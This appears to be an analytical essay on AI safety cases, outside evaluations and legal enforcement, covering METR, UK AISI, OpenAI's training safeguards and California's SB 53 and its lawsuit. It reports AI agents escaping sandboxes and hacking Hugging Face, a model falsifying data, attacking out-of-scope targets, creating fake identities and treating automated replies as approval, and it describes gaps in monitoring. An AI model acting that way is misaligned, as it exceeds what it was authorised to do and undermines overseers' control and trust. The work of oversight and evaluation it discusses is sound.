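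One of the company's other ratings depended on a safeguard that had not been working as assumed. Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026). Anyone relying on the published rating during those months had no way to know about the gap. In the case for Model X, such a gap would have defeated the fourth sub-claim.

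ai.rud.is also pointed out that cyberattacks have no chapter of their own in the August report, although they did more than anything else to change its ratings. A reader could accept every argument in the report and still have no overall rating for the risk of cyberattacks. The report also described the situation as of 15 July, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that a month's delay had become quite a long time.

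### METR's attack on one argument

A reviewer can test a safety case by asking at each step whether the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is true. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) applied this test to Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, that AI research was an early indicator for other fields, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. Since the model had already passed most of the autonomy tests, the case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

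METR found that the survey could not support a rating of "very low". The survey asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was zero.

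The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the title that the survey concerned Anthropic's ASL-4 safety level, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, but did not contact employees whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR raised this, and Anthropic was expected to correct it.

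METR doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affected their work, because its own earlier experiments had found that people judge this poorly. It also rejected using the survey to infer the overall risk. A model that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction would not have fully automated AI research, but it could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic also had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields.

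METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but the months of use came after its release and so could not have justified it. The evidence for later models may be harder to gather. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between stronger models, and Axios reported that the company had become less confident.

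### OpenAI's cases before training

A model can cause harm while it is still in training, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. On 29 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write a structured safety argument before a training run. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

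The developer has to argue that training will not teach the model to misbehave, that the model cannot escape and that people will notice if it tries. To support the first argument, the developer should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test environment and block a run if signs of evaluation awareness exceed set limits. The automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI recommended testing containment by having models from earlier stages of training attack the sandbox. Monitoring should include records that nobody can alter and alerts that can pause a run.

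Several senior leaders should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* named the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The safety case should also count in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for the run. These rules give research managers a reason to take the case seriously, but every reviewer works for the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wanted the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too.

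OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thought following the guidelines in full would be far better than current practice, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about arguments based on a list of dangers, presumably because a list leaves out dangers nobody has thought of.

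By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the wording does not guarantee either in every case.

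OpenAI has some evidence for its claims about monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is limited evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it built the system. A new incident in September was a better test, and monitoring worked even though containment failed. A model reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

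That success does not show that monitoring would catch a model trying to avoid it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. A reviewer should therefore accept that the monitoring caught one real escape, but ask for new attempts to evade it before accepting that it would catch most of them.

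### When the decision comes first

A safety case can look thorough and still be worthless if the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and the defence company QinetiQ had worked on the aircraft's safety case over the previous few years.

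Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so the people preparing the safety case assumed the aircraft were safe and treated the case as paperwork. They missed the danger of fuel coming into contact with a very hot air duct, and BAE left about 40% of the hazards it had identified unresolved. QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent adviser, but it did not check the work properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case could have prevented the accident.

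AI developers could make the same mistake. By the time a company writes a case for release, it has paid for the training, and customers may be waiting. It can also point to earlier models that millions of people have used without a catastrophe, much as the Nimrod's defenders could point to its years of flying. METR used public experience of Opus 4.6 to judge Opus 4.6, which is sound, but the same experience would be much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

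Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage this mistake. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret what they find as support. She wanted them to look for ways the system could be unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches, which is still a fair reason to be cautious about relying on them for AI.

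Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short and clear, and making people who know the system responsible for them. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers consider a risk case, arguing that the AI system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. OpenAI's guidelines ask for something similar on a smaller scale: written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain how. Dissents and pre-mortems are most useful if staff write them before anyone has promised a release date and have nothing to lose by being persuasive.

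It is also a good sign if a company's reviews sometimes stop something. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to go beyond what users had authorised. In that case, at least, the company had not irreversibly committed to the release before seeing the evidence. But GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of what would happen if the safety case failed for a model that OpenAI badly needed.

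### Whether an outsider can reject a case

No frontier developer appears to have published both a complete safety case and the evidence an outsider would need to reject it. Anthropic has come closest. It publishes the steps of its argument, so critics can identify which ones they dispute. But it redacts some sensitive details, and METR found that the February section on automated research relied substantially on evidence that was not public. OpenAI has published guidelines for its training cases and some of the evidence behind them. Readers can criticise the guidelines but cannot tell from them whether the case for a particular training run was sound.

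A rejection by an outside reviewer also has no automatic effect. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's rating, and Opus 4.6 stayed on the market throughout the review. Even if METR had disagreed with the rating itself, the review would not have required Anthropic to withdraw the model.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability. For the first limit, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published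 for its own models.

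## Letting governments and outside evaluators test the claim

Outside evaluators usually cannot reject a developer's safety case, but they can test the model themselves and publish results the developer did not look for. Most of this testing is voluntary. The developer and the evaluator agree on terms beforehand, and these limit what the results can prove.

### What the two sides agree

The terms first set what an evaluator can access. It may only be able to send requests to the model, or it may also see the model's written reasoning, earlier versions from training, and internal records. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when Apollo Research tested Astra before release, it could read Astra's reasoning but not that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo therefore had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring how often the models recognised a test.

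Apollo also had only three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. A developer that quoted the 17 in 10,000 figure without Apollo's conclusion would be using Apollo's name to support a claim Apollo had declined to make.

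Outside evaluators can test a model with its safeguards on or off. OpenAI (2026) said in August that some outside cybersecurity tests deliberately lower them to measure what a model can do rather than how it behaves for customers. In December, UK AISI ran such a test on a simulated company network that it had expected to defeat every model released in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the model's true success rate on this network were below 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The result is strong evidence of the model's ability, but it does not show that a customer could do the same, because the models ran without the public version's guardrails.

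UK AISI also disclosed that it had made a setup error, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than intended, Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they are partly inside a network than of how they would get in.

UK AISI published these results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, so the first customers didn't have them when deciding whether to buy it. The British prime minister saw the findings before the public did. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released product had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

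The developer normally decides whether to release the model, whatever the evaluator finds.

### The American review of Astra

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A presidential order in June provided for reviews of up to 30 days before release but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

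The government influenced releases that month anyway. At the administration's request, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom officials had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after releasing them, to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic.

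Officials had no settled procedure for this. The request to OpenAI came from the White House, and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, accepted that a government should be able to recall dangerous models but called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

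The administration finalised its review framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration had reviewed Astra by then, but Axios' report on the review named no agency and gave no findings. CAISI probably did some of the technical work, since its job is to test unreleased models, but the public cannot tell what the reviewers looked for or how they judged the results.

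An unpublished review can still make a safety claim more credible if a bad result would have stopped the release. Let P be the chance, before the review, that the claim is true. Suppose the reviewers would notice a false claim with probability d, and that noticing it would stop the release with probability b. If the developer always releases a model when the claim is true, the chance that the claim is true for a model that comes out is

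P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − db)).

With P at 80% and d at 50%, the chance rises to 89% if the reviewers can always stop a release and stays at 80% if they never can, however expert they are. The restrictions on Sol suggest that b is above zero, but officials imposed them because of what the model could do, not because they had caught OpenAI in a false claim. The public therefore has little idea how large d or b is, and an unpublished review should raise its confidence only slightly.

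Officials could improve on this without helping an attacker. They could publish which version of the model they tested, how long they tested it, which safeguards were on, what kinds of risk they examined, and whether the developer released the model despite a serious objection. Even a one-page notice with those facts would let outsiders roughly estimate d and b.

### Two results for the same model

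Astra's release also produced two results that seem to contradict each other. OpenAI's internal test of how models use a computer found far fewer misaligned outcomes for Astra than for Sol, while UK AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often.

OpenAI placed the models in realistic workplace software, such as email, messaging and sales applications. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions gave them chances to do something the user did not want, such as making an unauthorised purchase or disclosing private data. Every task could be completed safely. The system card gives the rates but not the number of tasks.

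The fall from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra comes from tests without the default policy that tells the models when to stop and ask for approval. With that policy, which applies in ordinary use, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra's rate was therefore a little under two-fifths of Sol's for ordinary users, compared with less than a fifth without the policy.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a technical report by UK AISI, describes difficult hacking challenges that the institute gave the models in a simulation. Each challenge named a permitted target, and the institute counted attacks on anyone else, such as the people who maintain open-source software. In the simulation, internet access appeared to be available by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. Other language models simulated everything the tested model interacted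 with, so no attack could reach a real system.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The classifiers that should block such attacks were off during these runs.

| | OpenAI's workplace test | UK AISI's simulation |
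|---|---|---|
| Task | Office work with unclear instructions | Difficult hacking challenges |
| What counts | Any misaligned outcome | A completed attack on an out-of-scope target |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% (8.0% with the default policy) | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% (3.0% with the default policy) | 29.2% |

Press accounts of UK AISI's result give these percentages without the number of runs. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If those runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real for this set of scenarios.

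The rate depends heavily on scenarios and instructions. In an earlier batch, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in a later comparison, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when UK AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope.

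That comparison probably used the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of bounds. Scenarios chosen for their bad results tend to give milder results on a second try, so some of the fall may be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 2 in the larger batch. Clear instructions seem to help a great deal, though they did not stop the attacks completely.

### How both results can be true

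The two tests put the models in different situations. OpenAI had trained Astra for something close to the first, teaching it to be careful before consequential actions and to follow the policy on asking for approval. This works well if a person answers. In UK AISI's simulations, Sol never asked for permission, but Astra often did and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI's training may have taught Astra to ask before acting but not what to do when no person answers.

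Skill may also explain part of the gap. The chance that a model completes an attack is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. If both models tried in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, they would complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, even though they were equally willing to attack. But skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because UK AISI also found that Astra took various unsanctioned actions more often than Sol, including creating fake identities to deceive developers.

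The simulation could distort the result in either direction. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their scope. UK AISI says it saw similar harm in its own work in July, when models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. All but two of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two involved Sol with its classifiers off.

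Which model causes fewer failures overall depends on the work it does. Suppose a share s of tasks resemble UK AISI's scenarios and the rest resemble OpenAI's workplace test with its default policy. If the rates hold, Astra fails less often than Sol when

3.0(1 − s) + 29.2s < 8.0(1 − s) + 6.3s,

which means s must be below about 18%. Few users' work comes close to that. But this treats every failure as equally bad. If an attack on outside software does 100 times as much harm as an office mistake, the limit falls to about 0.2%. Both tests used deliberately difficult situations, and OpenAI's product has classifiers that UK AISI turned off, so these are not forecasts. They do show how a model can be safer for most customers and more dangerous to people who never use it.

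OpenAI's summary of the system card describes Astra as stronger than Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The simulation using OpenAI's internal coding tasks supports this overall, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. UK AISI's result is a clear counterexample to the general claim. OpenAI should have limited the claim to the kinds of work it had tested.

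To its credit, OpenAI published UK AISI's first results on the day it released the model. But the results appear well into the system card, without a figure for Sol, and are missing from the seven-point summary at the start. Readers did not learn that Astra did worse than Sol on this test until UK AISI published its own account on 28 September.

### Evaluators inside the company

Even a good test of a model cannot show whether its developer keeps its safety promises. In September, Amodei called for developers to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

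OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

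On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded assessments. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out their terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second study was still under discussion |
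| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The assessors can see material that no outside test would reveal. Apollo, for example, gets training data, models' rewards, intermediate versions and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR sets its own priorities within its chosen training run.

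Access to people is much narrower. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

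These limits matter most when a manager would prefer to hide the problem. Suppose five employees know that a team skipped a safety test. If none of them is on the approved list and the assessors cannot read internal messages, the assessors may never find out. They can still find a fault that appears in the training records, so the arrangement is better suited to checking models than the company's conduct.

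OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors publish. Apollo will write two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo may explain how the removals affect those conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This improves on the summer's terms because readers will at least know that something is missing.

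Money could affect the assessors' independence too. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing they need. An assessor that also depended on OpenAI for fees might worry about losing the next contract, while one that refused them would need other funding. thezvi cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thought the new arrangement between OpenAI and Goodfire looked much like contract work. Each assessment report should state who paid for the work and what other business the two sides have discussed.

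In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, despite Altman's public commitment. Employee-like access would normally include speaking to colleagues without permission and seeing internal messages. OpenAI has not kept its promise yet, though the pilots could be a step towards doing so.

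### The White House accord

OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

Internal controls are a company's own rules and checks, such as a rule about who must approve a release. An auditor can examine whether staff follow them, and can report to a board committee instead of the managers responsible for the model. An audit could show whether a company does what it claims to do, which is difficult to establish by testing a model. Even a perfect audit would not show that the model was safe, because a company could follow weak controls exactly.

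The accord is voluntary, so it does not itself give anyone a legal right to make a signatory appoint an auditor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI's 'bad things'*, contrasted the accord with Amodei's proposal for a regulator that could require tests and audits and block or reverse a release.

OpenAI's November programme is the clearest follow-up so far. The company wrote that the assessments support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They partly do, because Apollo and Transluce will examine some of OpenAI's safeguards and tests. But thezvi observed that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main thing an auditor of internal controls would check. Naming an auditor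 to check this and publishing the auditor's instructions would be better evidence that the accord has changed anything.

### Whether consent is enough

One advantage of voluntary testing is that it can begin as soon as a developer and an evaluator agree, without waiting for a law. It can also bring in skills the developer lacks. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not use the flaws. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

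The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessors may be especially useful in classified or highly specialised fields, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. Developers worry that embedded evaluators will take valuable information to rivals, but strict confidentiality may persuade them to reveal code and unreleased models they would otherwise withhold.

A developer that allows one test can refuse the next or narrow its scope. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment at OpenAI, but the resulting study covered one training run. Governments can also lose interest. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and one of its directors left after four days when White House officials became concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. A testing body that depends on the goodwill of the companies and the administration could disappear just as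 the models become more dangerous.

Evaluators that need a developer's permission may also hesitate to criticise it. UK AISI's experience is encouraging, because it published its finding about Astra's attacks in September and still received a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But UK AISI is a government body with an international reputation, and a small private evaluator might feel less secure.

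A developer can also present an outside test as if it were approval. Google cited UK AISI's testing this way during the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI could also truthfully say that UK AISI had tested Astra before release, although the test found that the model attacked targets outside its task. A developer that mentions an outside test should always say what the evaluator concluded and link to the evaluator's account.

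Voluntary agreements made in advance could prevent some of these problems. A developer could promise to announce any test it refuses or cuts short, let the evaluator publish on a fixed date, and answer serious objections in writing before release. It could still break those promises, but outsiders would be able to see that it had.

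## Holding a developer to its claim by law

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise loses some credibility, but if it breaks the law, a court can fine it, order it to change how it works or make it repay people. American law rarely sets a standard for how safe an AI model has to be, so legal pressure on developers is often about whether they told the truth about safety and followed their published policies.

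### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its most demanding requirements apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

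California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds, so a company with a lax framework could lawfully release a model that a stricter competitor would have to hold back. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

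Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played. It can do this in a system card. The Seoul commitments set no such deadline. The law exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but a developer would struggle to use that exemption for an "experimental" model open to the general public.

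Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are normally due every three months, though *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that another reasonable schedule is allowed. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

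SB 53 forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. A large developer must not mislead people about its compliance with its framework either. Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

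- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers would fall outside this ban, though other laws might cover it.

The ban exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believes that a model is safe, but has no good evidence for it, would meet only the first condition.

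Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Smaller frontier developers also must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. Amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

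The amendments also narrowed the duty to report incidents. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break into another company's computers without the developer having to report it to the state.

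### An ambiguous promise

In February 2026, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, led to a dispute that could have become the first test of SB 53. OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity. Its framework calls for safeguards against a model with that rating acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

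OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had explained what it meant in the model's system card. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its internal experts had confirmed this.

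The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Its evidence therefore better supported the claim that its tests had found no long-range autonomy than the claim that the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

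SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, if the company's reading of its framework was sincere and reasonable. But the exception covers only statements, not the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a developer that misreads its framework in good faith may still have violated it. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't require them to interpret a safety framework that way.

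The timing also counts against OpenAI, because it published its clarification alongside the model and nobody outside the company could challenge its interpretation before the release. If OpenAI had clarified the framework a month earlier, there would have been much less reason to suspect that it chose the interpretation to fit the model.

The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 set a low bar: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Even that requirement is hard to enforce when the company can plausibly dispute what its plan commits it to.

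### California's suit against OpenAI

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older law. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation in September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He then served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

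The suit makes two claims against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

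Only part of the case concerns what OpenAI said. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and alleges that the company had trained models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

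"Constant oversight" is the easier half of that assurance to disprove. People can argue about how strict a control has to be, but one long gap in monitoring would show that oversight was not constant. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The state still has to show what OpenAI promised, when it made the promise, and that the promise was likely to mislead people. California courts don't require the state to show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone for this kind of claim.

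The Unfair Competition Law also avoids some of SB 53's limits. The state does not have to connect a misleading statement to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The nuisance claim does not depend on a statement, so OpenAI could lose on it even if everything it told the public was true.

The complaint says OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports, and IBTimes UK points out that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many of these cases may not have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, since most kinds of incident it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. An investigation could therefore uncover events that the law does not require developers to report.

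OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Other labs' failures may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable for the industry. They do not help it against the allegation that it misled people, because the escape of a competitor's agents has no bearing on whether OpenAI's promise of constant oversight was true.

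The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop report cited in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as saying the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". If the case goes forward, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents it has withheld.

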